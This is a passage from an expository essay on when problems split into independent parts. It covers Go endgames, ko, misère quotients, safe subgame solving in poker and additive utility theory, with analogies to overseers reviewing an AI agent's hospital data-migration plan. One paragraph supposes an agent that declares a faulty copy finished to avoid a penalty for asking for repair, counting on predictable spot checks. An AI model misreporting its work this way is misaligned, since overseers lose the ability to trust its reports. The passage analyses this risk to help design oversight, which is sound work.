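where *A* is huge. When Left moves in one of them, Right must take the other, or lose more than the rest of the board is worth. Left therefore decides whether the switch {*x* | −*x*} stays in the game or disappears. The value of *A* falls steeply from pair to pair, so the players have to deal with the pairs in order.

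At the end, the players take the surviving switches from largest to smallest, so Left's total *L* is the largest number, minus the next, plus the next, and so on. In one further region, Right chooses whether the final score is *L* − *S* or *S* − *L*, where *S* is a target fixed in advance. Left needs at least 0 either way, so Left wins only if *L* equals *S*. To play well, Left must find a selection of numbers that makes *L* equal *S*, which is NP-hard. If Right makes some of the selections, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard.

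Each region here has only a few positions, and no move in one region affects what is possible in another. The difficulty comes from the shared turn and the exact total. Because of them, how good a choice is depends on all the other choices, even though each is simple within its own region.

Hanner's limits still hold for these sums, but they are too wide to help, because the temperatures are of the same order as *A*, which is enormous, while the winner may depend on a single point. Yedwab notes that no efficient method can guarantee an error below some fixed number of points unless P equals PSPACE. If one existed, we could multiply all the scores by a large factor, apply the method, and read off the exact answer.

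Yedwab doubted that the proof would carry over to Go, because it uses exponentially large scores and a Go board has to be big enough to hold the points it is worth. *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (Wolfe 2002) avoids this problem by using fractions. A blocked corridor of *n* empty points can contribute a fraction as small as 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ to a game value, so a small area can encode a very fine difference. The result covers endgames in which living stones separate the areas from one another and each area has a game tree of manageable size. It doesn't conflict with the speed of decomposition search on published problems, because a hardness result concerns the worst cases.

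Mean and temperature may also give no information about who wins. In *A Tractability Gap Beyond Nim-Sums*, Burke, Huntemann and colleagues (2024) study "superstars", games in which any move leaves a single Nim heap. Moving first in a superstar gains no points and can affect only who gets the last move. Means and temperatures therefore cannot distinguish a winning sum of superstars from a losing one. The researchers prove that finding the winner is NP-hard, even though each superstar is already in its simplest form and adding Nim heaps is easy.

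In other cases, a short summary of each region exists but is hard to compute. In Undirected Geography, players take turns moving a token around a network, deleting each point it leaves, and a player who cannot move loses. The winner on one network can be found in polynomial time, but *Winning the War by (Strategically) Losing Battles* (Burke, Ferland and Teng, 2021) shows that finding the winner of two such games played side by side is PSPACE-hard. Each game is equivalent to a Nim heap, and comparing the two heap sizes would reveal the winner, but computing those sizes is also PSPACE-hard. Unless P equals PSPACE, no general, efficient method can summarise two such games so that someone else can efficiently solve their sum, even though each game is easy to solve alone.

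### What a reviewer would have to report

All of this concerns games, but overseers face a similar problem when otherwise independent parts of a plan need the same person's time. Suppose copying the records and switching the logins in the hospital's plan use separate systems, but only one engineer is on duty overnight. A failed copy would interrupt service for 1 hour if the engineer dealt with it immediately, and for 9 hours otherwise. A failed login switch would interrupt service for 2 hours if dealt with immediately, and for 4 hours otherwise. Each reviewer assumes the engineer will be free, finds the risk acceptable and approves that part.

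If both parts fail on the same night, the interruptions total at least 5 hours, not the 3 you get by adding the reviewers' figures. They total 11 if the engineer goes to the logins first. The overseer cannot see this from two passes or from the scores 1 and 2. With two figures for each part, one with immediate attention and one without, the overseer could see that the engineer saves 8 hours by starting with the copy and only 2 by starting with the logins. These figures serve the same purpose as the two stops, and they can fall short in the same way. If fixing the copy created an urgent second job, the overseer would need to know that too.

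Berlekamp's version of temperature suggests another way to handle shared attention. In *The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games* (Berlekamp, 1996), the players bid for the right to move instead of alternating, and the means and the temperature then determine the final score exactly. An overseer could similarly ask each reviewer how much delay elsewhere would be worth accepting to get the engineer immediately. But Hanner's limit on the error would not apply to the answers, because it relies on two players taking turns, and an AI agent may take many steps before the engineer takes one.

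## How regions of a game come to affect each other

In the examples so far, players could move in only one region each turn, but a move in one region left the others unchanged. *Conditional combinatorial games and their application to analyzing capturing races in Go* (Müller, 2003) describes such independence as rare in Go. Ko, weak boundaries and shared liberties all let a move in one region change what players can do in another. Even when no move affects another region, analyzing regions separately can fail because of a different winning condition or hidden information.

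Müller invented a game called Prime-Nim to show that one small rule can make the parts of a game depend on each other. It is ordinary Nim with the added rule that the total number of objects left after each move must be prime. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the only legal moves are to remove one object from any heap, leaving 11, or to take the whole heap of 5, leaving 7. The heap of 3 can therefore only shrink to 2, but next to a single heap of 6 it could only shrink to 1. A player can't list the legal moves in one heap without counting the objects in the others.

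His general remedy keeps the local tree but labels each move with a condition on the rest of the board, such as "legal if the new total is prime". This makes the dependence explicit, but much of the theory no longer applies. Games no longer have negatives, so we can't test whether *G* and *H* are interchangeable by playing *G* − *H*. We also can't always drop a region worth 0, because it may affect whether a condition holds somewhere else.

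### Ko

The ko rule stops a player from immediately capturing back when that would repeat the position, so that player must first move somewhere else. Müller writes the simplest case as a pair of positions that lead to each other:

*A* = {1 | *B*}, *B* = {*A* | 0}.

At *A*, Black can settle the ko and keep one point, or White can capture and reach *B*. At *B*, White can settle the ko for a score of 0, or Black can recapture if the ko rule allows it.

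Suppose it is White's turn at *A* and the only other open region is {{10 | 0} | 0}. Black can threaten to take ten points there, but White can cancel the threat by replying, so both stops are 0. White captures the stone in the ko. Black makes the ten-point threat, White replies, and Black may now recapture. White has no threat left, so Black settles the ko and scores 1. Without the other region, White would have captured and then settled the ko at 0, so that region changes who gets the point even though it adds nothing to the score on its own.

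Müller and Gasser found a way to check whether ko affects a region's value without examining the rest of the board. Their program first forbids only Black from repeating an earlier position, which gives the region's value if White wins every ko. It then forbids only White from doing so, which gives the value if Black wins every ko. If the two values are equal, ko makes no difference to the region, and the program can add the region's value to those of the other regions as usual.

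Simply deleting the repeating moves can make the bound too pessimistic. In one of Müller and Gasser's examples, this gave {2∗ | ∗} when White wins the kos, where 2∗ means 2 + ∗. Their program therefore goes through the tree repeatedly, replacing each deleted move with the value it found for that position on the previous pass, until nothing changes. The result was {2∗ | 1}, whether White or Black won the kos. Müller and Gasser report that the process always stopped in practice, but they could not prove that it must.

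A region's mean value can depend on which player wins its kos, and the gap between the two possible means shows how many points are at stake. In the most complex ko position from the main test set, the gap was only 1/32 of a point. In another region, the mean was 3 if Black won the kos and 2 if White did. To decide which value is closer to the truth, a player has to count the ko threats on the rest of the board.

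Dividing the board can also hide a threat. Kishimoto and Müller's *Dynamic Decomposition Search* describes a group that needs an eye in an area made of two regions. White can start a ko in one region, but Black has a threat in the other. A search of the whole area finds that threat and shows that White needs an extra threat from outside. Searching each region separately, only for eyes, misses the threat and gives the wrong result, that Black needs outside help. To correct this, the program would have to look for threats in every other region whenever a local search ended in a ko. Kishimoto and Müller had not built this, and limited their method to eyes that the defender can make without winning a ko.

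### Boundaries that are only nearly safe

A position can narrowly fail the strict tests for safe boundary stones. Müller and Gasser show this by removing one stone from a board that had divided into independent regions. Some of White's boundary stones now die if Black gets every move in three regions. Analysing any one region alone would not reveal the danger, because Black needs the moves in all three.

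As before, merging the three regions keeps the analysis exact. For practical play, Müller and Gasser suggest that a program might ignore the connection, assume that the stones are safe, and analyse the regions separately. Black is unlikely to get all those moves in a row, but the result is no longer a proof.

Kishimoto and Müller proposed a compromise between searching regions separately and searching them together. Suppose a wall of the attacker's stones separates two regions, and the attacker can connect it to safe stones at either of two empty points, one in each region. If the defender takes one point, the attacker can take the other, so the wall holds as long as the attacker replies. The program assumes the attacker will reply and searches the regions separately. If the defender takes one of the points in a line of play and the attacker doesn't reply, the program searches both regions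 together from there.

They prove that if this search finds an eye that doesn't depend on ko, the defender can make that eye whatever the attacker does in either region. Their proof covers searches in which positions cannot repeat. They do not know whether the method can always establish that no eye exists. Establishing that may require searching the whole area again, so a search that finds an eye is more reliable than one that fails to find an eye.

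The looser boundaries are attractive because strict ones do not always help much. Strict boundaries made Kishimoto and Müller's program about 66 times faster on a set of problems that were already completely or mostly divided, but only 1.2 times faster on 157 problems not designed to be divided.

### Shared liberties

A block's *liberties* are the empty points next to it, which the opponent must fill to capture it. In a capturing race, two players have neighbouring blocks, and each tries to fill the liberties of the other's block first. If the blocks share a liberty, a player who fills it brings both blocks closer to capture.

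In Go, a Black block and a White block can have no eyes and share their only two liberties. Whoever fills one leaves both blocks with a single liberty, and the opponent then captures by filling the last one. Neither player should move there, so both blocks survive in a standoff called *seki*. An analyst who looked only at White's block would see two points for Black to fill and miss that filling the first one loses Black's own block.

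Shared liberties can also reverse the result of a race in which each side's separate liberties stay the same. Nakamura (2009), in *Counting liberties in Go capturing races*, gives a formula of Müller's for simple races. Let Δ be the number of liberties that belong only to the attacker's block, minus the number that belong only to the defender's, and let *S* be the number they share. If the defender has no eye, an attacker who moves first wins the race when

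Δ ≥ 0, if *S* = 0, and Δ ≥ *S* − 1, if *S* > 0.

An attacker who is one liberty ahead therefore wins with up to two shared liberties, but not with three. If the defender has an eye, the attacker needs Δ ≥ *S*, so a one-liberty lead is not enough when there are two shared liberties.

Treating both blocks and their shared liberties as a single region fixes this. That region can sometimes be divided again in a different way. Nakamura treats the areas containing only one block's liberties as separate games, in which the score is the number of moves the opponent needs to fill them. In an area with value {4 | 0}, for instance, Black secures four liberties by moving first but has none if White moves first. Adding these values and adjusting the total for the turn each move uses shows who wins the race. In one full-board problem, this method finds winning first moves in a race that is effectively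 decided by the eleventh move, although the capture takes 49 moves. The method requires that the blocks share no liberties or only simple ones, so more complicated contact between them must still be analysed as a whole.

### A different winning condition

In *misère play*, the player who makes the last move loses. This barely changes the strategy for Nim. In *Misère Games and Misère Quotients*, Siegel (2018) advises playing as usual until your move would leave only heaps of 1, and then leaving an odd number of them. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning first move is still to take two objects from the heap of 3.

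However, the values no longer work, because pairs of identical heaps no longer cancel. The second player still wins with two heaps of 2, but the player to move wins on an empty table, since the opponent lost by making the last move.

A region's value would need to contain much more information in misère play than in normal play. Siegel counts the different values of games that last at most five moves and always give both players the same moves, and finds 6 in normal play but 4,171,780 in misère play. For games of at most six moves, there are more than 2⁴¹⁷¹⁷⁷⁹ values in misère play.

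A *misère quotient* reduces this number by asking for less. Two positions no longer have to be interchangeable in every possible sum, only in sums made from a chosen set of games. If we allow only Nim heaps of 1 and 2, every position falls into one of six classes:

| Heaps of 2 | Even number of 1s, or none | Odd number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| None | First player wins | Second player wins |
| Odd number | First player wins | First player wins |
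| Even number, at least two | Second player wins | First player wins |

When we combine a position with other heaps of 1 and 2, we only need to know which of these classes it is in. For example, one heap of 2 and three heaps of 2 are in the same class, so we can replace one with the other. For the game Kayles, Siegel similarly reduces all sums of heaps of up to 120 objects to a finite multiplication table.

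But adding a new kind of game to the set can separate positions that used to be equivalent. Siegel gives a game that distinguishes one heap of 2 from three heaps of 2. Someone using a misère quotient therefore has to specify in advance which games may appear, and recheck the classes if that list grows. Some quotients are also infinite, even when the set is built from finitely many games.

### Hidden information

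*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes a coin game in which the best play in one branch depends on payoffs in another branch that the players did not take. Only Player 1 sees how a fair coin has landed. Player 1 can either sell the coin, gaining 0.5 if it landed heads and losing 0.5 if it landed tails, or play. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 guesses how the coin landed. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong.

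Let *q* be the probability that Player 2 guesses heads. Playing is then worth 1 − 2*q* to Player 1 if the coin lands heads and 2*q* − 1 if it lands tails. In each case, Player 1 chooses to play or sell, whichever is worth more.

| Player 2's guess | Player 1's best result on heads | Player 1's best result on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.5, by selling | 1, by playing | 0.75 |
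| Always tails | 1, by playing | −0.5, by selling | 0.25 |
| Heads 25% of the time | 0.5, either way | −0.5, either way | 0 |

Player 1 can always average 0 by selling, so an optimal strategy for Player 2 is to guess heads 25% of the time. If we swap the sale values, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time instead. The branch where Player 2 guesses, which is reached only if Player 1 does not sell, is the same in both cases. An analyst who studied that branch alone could not choose between 25% and 75%.

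The same problem arises in poker on a much larger scale. Poker programs usually compute a rough strategy, called a *blueprint*, for the whole game in advance. During play, they improve that strategy for the part of the game they reach, called a *subgame*. The simplest method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe* subgame solving.

In the paper's example, the blueprint is for Player 1 to play 3/4 of the time on heads and 1/2 of the time on tails. If Player 1 plays, the coin is therefore heads with probability 60%, so under the unsafe method Player 2 always guesses heads. But Player 1 can then switch to selling on heads and playing on tails, which averages 0.75. The local improvement made Player 2's overall strategy worse, because the original blueprint, though poor in that Player 2 sometimes gave up without guessing, would have held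 Player 1 to an average of 0.5.

*Safe* subgame solving prevents this by adding an imaginary option to the subgame that the program solves. Before Player 2 guesses, Player 1 can leave and receive the most they could have won there against the blueprint, which is 0 on heads and 0.5 on tails. Player 2 can always hold Player 1 to these amounts by keeping the blueprint, so a solution never lets Player 1 win more than them in either case. If Player 2 always guesses, *q* must be between 50% and 75%. Player 1 then averages between 0.25 and 0.5, no more than against the blueprint.

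The best choice, 25%, is outside this range because it would raise the value of playing on heads from 0 to 0.5. This increase would do no harm, since Player 1 can already get 0.5 by selling, but the program can determine this only by examining the other branch. Brown and Sandholm call this slack a *gift* and add it to the amount that Player 1 is allowed to win in the subgame.

Two subgames can't both use the whole gift. Suppose that playing leads to one of two identical subgames with equal probability, and that under the blueprint, playing is worth 0 to Player 1 on heads. Player 2 could safely let the value rise to 1 in one subgame, because the average would be 0.5, which Player 1 can get by selling. If Player 2 did this in both, the average would be 1, which is more than Player 1 can get by selling. The program therefore has to divide the gift between the subgames, for example by letting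 the value of each rise to 0.5.

Brown and Sandholm measured how much a perfect opponent could win against strategies for a simplified form of Texas hold'em. The blueprints grouped similar hands and treated the hands in each group as identical, so more groups meant a more detailed blueprint. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (a standard bet) per hand, and lower is better.

| Groups of hands | Blueprint | Unsafe | Safe | Safe, with divided gifts |
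|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 283.7 | 65.59 | 179.6 | 134.0 |
| 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.22 | 101.7 | 72.22 |
| 30,000 | 41.41 | 396.8 | 23.11 | 18.80 |

The method in the last column also looks for the largest possible improvement over the blueprint, so gifts do not account for the whole difference between the safe methods. The unsafe method was much better with the two rougher blueprints but made the best blueprint almost ten times worse, which no one could have predicted from its good average results.

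### Newer methods for hidden information

A safe solution is guaranteed to be no worse than the blueprint, but it can still be bad if the blueprint is bad. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows that solutions with the same value in the local problem can perform very differently in the full game. In one example, the blueprint gives up half the time, although giving up is always a mistake. Keeping this blueprint still counts as a safe solution, because the opponent opts out of the subgame and the mistake doesn't affect the local result. The paper proposes making the opponent enter the subgame with at least a small probability, so that bad play there does affect the local result. In the paper's experiments, this could more than halve the amount a perfect opponent could win.

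Other researchers have accepted a weaker guarantee in order to handle larger games. In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board, and a traditional safe solution can require a set of 10¹⁸ positions. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that drops a position if its information shows that the opponent knows Obscuro can rule that position out. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and beat the top-ranked human player. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that a dropped position could in theory affect which move is right.

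*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) presents a method that avoids writing out the subgame. A small temporary neural network learns when the opponent would choose to leave, while the main network continues to train on the current position. In Battleship, the method won more than 80% of games against an opponent that did no extra training during play. However, it estimates the payoff for leaving by assuming that both players follow the blueprint, whereas the safety theorem requires the opponent's best possible result. The win rate is evidence that the method plays well, but it doesn't show that the safety guarantee still holds.

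With three or more players, even exact versions of the usual method can fail. In a two-player game, whatever the opponent gains is the program's loss, so limiting the opponent's gain protects the program. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which one player changes strategy, which moves 1 from a second player to a third. The first player's total stays the same, but the second player now has a reason to change strategy too. The problem is visible in the third player's result, but not in a check of how much the second player can gain compared with the blueprint, because the second player can only get back to their original total.

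Li and Huang therefore check each proposed change after computing it. Their test adds up how much each opponent could gain inside the subgame. It also accounts for errors in the solution, changes in the players' total payoff, and value the blueprint had left unused. The result is an upper limit on how much the change could increase any player's incentive to depart from the strategy. If the limit is too high, the program keeps the blueprint.

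Li and Huang tried their test on two small three-player poker games. The standard method made changes that exceeded the allowed increase 29% of the time in Kuhn poker and 2% of the time in Leduc poker. The test rejected all of these, but it also rejected many harmless changes, accepting only 41% of all changes in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the test took about 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes to compute the change. The proof applies when the program solves the subgame to the end. Li and Huang leave open how to extend it to programs that stop early and estimate the rest, as programs for large games often do.

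### Comparable problems in a plan

Each of these mechanisms has a rough counterpart in the hospital's plan, though only by analogy.

Ko resembles a rule or lock that blocks an action until something happens elsewhere. Suppose copying the records and updating staff logins both need exclusive access to the database, and a job that loses access can't take it back until another job has run. A trivial job that nobody would review could then determine which of the two finishes first. The engineer could judge the copying twice, once assuming it always loses access and once assuming it always wins. If it is safe in both cases, and every mixture of wins and losses falls between them, the engineer doesn't need to know the order. In Go, the mixtures fall between the two extremes because of how Müller and Gasser construct their bounds, but in a computer system they may not.

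The boundary around the hospital's records is also only nearly safe. A faulty copy does no lasting harm while the old store exists, and deleting the old store is recoverable while the backups exist. But the records are lost if the copy is faulty, the agent deletes the old store, and the shorter retention period removes the backups. Three reviewers could each approve one of these parts because the other two seem to provide protection. The overseer should judge the three together, or make sure that someone will stop the deletion as soon as the copy fails, which works only if that person can respond before the agent's next step.

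Shared liberties correspond to a limited resource that two parts of a plan both use up, such as disk space. The server may have room for the copy or for the files needed for the restart, but not for both. Two parts can also block each other, much like seki, if the login switch waits for the database to restart while the restart waits for the login switch to finish. Each wait looks reasonable on its own, but together they stop the plan. The same reviewer needs to look at both parts, although it may still be possible to check their other requirements separately.

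Changing a game's winning condition is like adding a requirement for the whole plan. Suppose the hospital wants to limit the total time that service is interrupted, so each reviewer reports how many minutes one part will interrupt it. If the hospital then decides that doctors must always have at least one way to read a patient's allergies, those figures are no longer enough, even if the parts haven't changed and don't affect each other, because the overseer would need to know which systems will be unavailable and when. Adding a seventh part could also make the reports inadequate, much as adding a new game can split classes in a misère quotient.

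Suppose the agent can tell whether the copy is faulty but the overseer can't, and the agent can either send it for a full repair or declare it finished and face a spot check. How suspicious the overseer should be during the spot check depends partly on what happens to agents that ask for a repair. If asking is penalized, an agent trained to avoid the penalty has more reason to declare a faulty copy finished. A reviewer who studied only the copies declared finished in the past could misjudge the next one if the repair process had changed since. This case is most like the coin game when the agent's interests oppose the overseer's and the agent can anticipate the checks, which may not be true of a particular AI system.

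Gifts have a simpler counterpart that doesn't require an opponent. If the hospital can tolerate one hour without access to its records, the reviewers of the copying and the restart might each approve a one-hour interruption. Each approval is correct if the other part causes no interruption, but together the two parts could interrupt access for two hours. The overseer has to divide the hour between the two parts before the reviews start.

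## When the worth of a plan is the sum of the worth of its parts

Adding up the worth of a plan's parts to get the worth of the whole has to be justified, because no rule makes the sum correct, as the rules of Go do for the points in each region. Economists and decision analysts have proved theorems about when it is correct. These theorems cover choices of any kind, so they apply to any plan that meets their conditions, without an analogy to games.

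These researchers, like overseers, wanted to score parts separately and add the scores because it is hard to compare options that differ in many ways at once. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) gives the example of a computer buyer, who can easily compare two machines that differ only in brand but finds it much harder if the processor, disk, screen, memory and price differ as well. An analyst therefore asks the buyer about a few features at a time and combines the answers into a score. This works only if the worth of each feature does not depend on the others.

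### Ranking the parts and adding them up

Suppose a plan has *n* parts, with several options for each, and *v*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is the worth of the plan that uses option *x*₁ for the first part, *x*₂ for the second, and so on. The value is *weakly separable* if the ranking of the options for any one part does not depend on the options chosen for the others. It is *additive* if

*v*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *v*₁(*x*₁) + … + *v*ₙ(*x*ₙ).

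Weak separability lets a reviewer rank the options for one part without looking at the rest. Choosing the best option for every part then gives the best plan, because switching one part at a time to its best option never makes the plan worse. This requires every combination of options to be possible. If the budget can't cover the best option for every part, someone must decide which parts get a lesser option, and the rankings for each part don't contain enough information to decide that.

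Additive value does. If one part loses 3 and another gains 5, the plan is better by 2, whatever the other parts are.

A value can be weakly separable without being additive. Say a factory's profit is *s* + *m* × *h*, where *s* is its savings on rent, *m* is the number of machines and *h* is the hours each machine runs. More of any of the three is always better, so each can be ranked alone. But giving up 5 in savings for one more machine is a good trade if the machines run for 8 hours and a bad one if they run for 2. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, likewise note that a stable ranking for each part alone is not enough to make value additive.

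### Debreu's theorem

The factory fails a stricter test called *coordinate independence*. The test requires that when two plans use the same option for one part, replacing that option with another in both plans never changes how the two plans rank. In the factory, a plan with savings of 10 and one machine beats a plan with savings of 5 and two machines by 12 to 9 when both run for 2 hours. When both run for 8 hours, the second plan wins by 21 to 18.

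Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, studied when a ranking of this kind comes from an additive value. In the version of the theorem given by Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, an additive value exists if:

- the options for each part form a connected set, meaning one without gaps, such as the amounts of money between two limits;
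- the ranking covers every pair of plans, contains no circles, and is continuous, so that tiny changes to a plan do not make it jump past others;
- the ranking is coordinate independent;
- at least three parts are *essential*, which means that changing them can change how good the plan is.

The functions *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ are then unique, except that we can choose a zero point for each and one unit for all of them. The common unit lets us trade a loss in one part against a gain in another. An overseer who can only say which of two plans is better could, in principle, recover numerical scores for the parts from those comparisons.

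Two essential parts are not enough. Suppose a left glove is worth 1, a right glove is worth 1, and every matching pair adds another 1. With *x* left gloves and *y* right gloves, the total is *x* + *y* + min(*x*, *y*). An extra glove of either kind is always an improvement, so the ranking is coordinate independent. Yet no additive value produces it, as these six collections prove:

| Left and right gloves | Worth | Left and right gloves | Worth |
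|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 5 | 7 | 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 0 and 5 | 5 |

The three collections in the left column contain 0, 1 and 2 left gloves and 1, 3 and 5 right gloves. The three in the right column contain the same numbers, combined differently, so the two columns would have the same total under any additive value. But the collections in the first two rows are tied, and in the third row the one on the right is worth more. The right column therefore has the higher total, so the value cannot be additive.

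Adding money as a third part exposes the problem. How much you would pay for another left glove depends on how many right gloves you have, which violates coordinate independence. With gloves alone, there is no third part to measure the left glove against. For two parts, Wakker therefore adds a requirement, the Thomsen condition, which rules out patterns like the one in the table.

The requirement that options have no gaps is hard for plans to meet, because many parts are either done or not done. For finite sets of options, Wakker notes that the exact conditions form an infinite list with no straightforward way to test them. These conditions rule out tables like the one above, of every length. Root and Sadler prove that in a related problem about games on networks, there is no limit to how long the tables may have to be.

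Only some of the parts need to be *solvable*, meaning that we can adjust them to exactly offset a change elsewhere. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* proves that coordinate independence is enough for the worth of the parts to add up if at least three parts are solvable, or if two are solvable and the Thomsen condition also holds. A plan with an adjustable cost, duration and number of staff could therefore also include yes-or-no steps.

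Checking independence can take less work than it seems. A group of parts is independent if the ranking of the options for the group does not depend on the rest of the plan. Six parts form 62 groups, not counting the whole plan. But *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) describes a theorem by W. M. Gorman that if two overlapping groups are each independent, then so are their union, their overlap and what remains of each without the other. For six parts, it is therefore enough to check five pairs: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on up to 5 and 6.

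### Uncertain outcomes and the interaction test

Debreu's theorem compares plans whose outcomes are certain. Adding up values under uncertainty requires a stronger condition.

A data centre has a main power line and two backups, a second line and a generator. Dropping only the second line saves 2, and dropping only the generator saves 3. Dropping both is worth −95 rather than 5, because the site then has no power if the main line fails.

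| | Keep the generator | Drop the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the second line | 0 | 3 |
| Drop the second line | 2 | −95 |

Now suppose the manager decides by tossing a coin. Under one policy, heads means dropping both backups and tails means keeping both. Under the other, heads means dropping only the second line and tails means dropping only the generator. Each backup has a 50% chance of being dropped under either policy, so someone responsible for only one would see no difference between the policies. But the first policy is worth −47.5 on average and the second 2.5.

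If value is additive, two gambles that give each part the same chances must be equally good. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defined independence as indifference between special pairs of gambles, and proved that value is additive when this condition holds. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of their textbook, call the condition *additive independence*. It means that only the chances for each part matter, not whether bad results tend to come together. Unlike Debreu's theorem, Fishburn's result works with only two parts.

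Setting the averages of the two gambles equal and rearranging gives a test. The *interaction* between two changes to a plan is

*v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither),

and it must be 0 if value is additive. For the backups it is −95 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −100. Someone who added the separate savings would expect to gain 5, and would be wrong by exactly that 100.

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) follows Fishburn's steps in a proof that also shows how to find the separate values when the interaction is always 0. The method is to choose a baseline option for each part, change one part at a time from the baseline, and add up the differences.

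The power example isn't even weakly separable, because dropping the second line gains 2 if the generator stays and loses 98 if the generator is dropped too. If dropping both backups were worth 4, the interaction would be only −1, and each would be worth dropping whether or not the other was dropped. Separate reviewers would then make the right decisions, although the sum of their figures would overstate the total saving.

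Sometimes an interaction comes only from the choice of scale. If two steps succeed independently, the chance that both succeed is the product of their separate chances. Raising each chance from 50% to 90% gives an interaction of 0.81 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.16. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales note, and leaves the ranking of the plans unchanged. Taking logarithms doesn't help in the power example, because no change of scale can undo a reversed ranking. It also doesn't help when we need to average over uncertain outcomes, because it changes how gambles compare.

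Testing pairs from a single starting point can miss an interaction among three parts. Suppose the data centre also has a bank of batteries, that dropping it would save 4, and that any one of the three backups is enough. Every pair of backups has an interaction of 0 while the third stays, but dropping all three is worth 2 + 3 + 4 − 100 = −91. To prove that value is additive, the overseer has to test every pair under every setting of the other parts. For six yes-or-no parts, that takes 15 × 16 = 240 tests, which use the values of all 64 possible plans. An overseer who could value all 64 would have little need to split the plan, so in practice the overseer has to rule out most interactions by understanding how the parts work.

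Keeney describes a weaker condition, *utility independence*, which allows a limited kind of interaction. The ranking of gambles on one part must not depend on the settings of the others, as long as those settings stay fixed. If this is true of both parts of a two-part plan, and we give the worst option for each a value of 0, then

*u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*y*) + *k* × *u*₁(*x*) × *u*₂(*y*).

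A single number *k* describes the whole interaction, and value is additive only if *k* = 0. If *k* is not 0, reviewers can still work separately, provided whoever combines their scores knows *k*. The data centre does not meet even this weaker condition, because the ranking for one backup reverses when the other is gone.

### When separate reports have to fit together

Parts of a plan often share variables, such as a date or a setting. The total value may then be a sum over overlapping groups of variables, for example *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*). The best choice of *x* depends on *z* only through *y*, and vice versa, so once *y* is fixed, two people can judge *x* and *z* separately. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) develops this idea of conditional independence, representing the variables as points in a graph.

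When variables are shared, the reviewers' reports must also be compatible with each other. Suppose three maintenance jobs, *x*, *y* and *z*, must each run on night 0 or night 1. One reviewer finds that *x* and *y* must run on different nights, another finds the same for *y* and *z*, and a third finds the same for *z* and *x*.

Any two of these reports agree on the job they share, since both allow it to run on either night. We can also satisfy any two reports at once. For example, running *x* and *z* on night 0 and *y* on night 1 satisfies the first two. But no schedule satisfies all three, because three jobs cannot all run on different nights when there are only two. Comparing the reports in pairs would not reveal this conflict.

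*Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2025) uses a close variant of this example to distinguish two kinds of consistency. Each report is a list of the combinations it allows. Two reports are *consistent* if some list of combinations for all their variables gives exactly those two reports when restricted to each one's variables. A set of reports is *globally consistent* if a single list does this for all of them.

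Consistency in pairs guarantees global consistency exactly when the pattern of overlaps between the reports is *acyclic*. If the pattern is cyclic, some sets of reports will still fit together, but there is always a set that agrees in pairs and fails as a whole. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020), in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, trace this result to N. N. Vorob'ev, who found it for probability distributions in 1962, and to Catriel Beeri, Ronald Fagin, David Maier and Mihalis Yannakakis, who found it for databases in 1983, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's work.

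A simple procedure, Graham's algorithm, tests whether a pattern is acyclic. Write down which variables each report covers, then repeat two steps for as long as possible:

1. delete any variable that appears in only one report;
2. delete any report whose variables all appear in another report.

The pattern is acyclic if the procedure leaves nothing behind. Reports on {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, D} form a chain, which the procedure removes from the ends. Reports on {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A} form a triangle like the one in the maintenance example. The procedure cannot start on the triangle because every variable appears in two reports and no report covers all the variables of another.

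The guarantee works because reports in an acyclic pattern can be ordered so that all the variables a new report shares with earlier ones appear together in a single earlier report. If the new report agrees with that one, it cannot conflict with the others. In the triangle, the last report shares one variable with each of the other two, and agreeing with each separately doesn't guarantee that all three are consistent.

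Adding one report can make a cyclic pattern acyclic. Atserias and Kolaitis (2025) consider reports on {A, B, C}, {C, D, E} and {E, F, A}, which overlap in a ring. A fourth report on {A, C, E} makes the pattern acyclic. The fourth reviewer has to consider the three shared variables together but can ignore B, D and F.

If two reports in an acyclic pattern disagree, the reviewers can delete from each report the combinations that the other rules out, and repeat this until every pair of reports agrees. Any combination that remains is part of a complete plan that every report allows. That plan may still be bad, because consistent reports can be wrong.

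The result also depends on what the reports contain. It holds for lists of allowed combinations, for probabilities, and for counts of how often each combination occurs. But if the counts can only be sums of 3s and 5s, as when goods come in packs of those sizes, even a chain of three reports can agree in pairs without all fitting together. For ordinary counts, *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) shows that deciding whether the reports fit together takes polynomial time if the pattern is acyclic and is NP-hard for any fixed cyclic pattern.

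### Treewidth: how far a problem is from splitting

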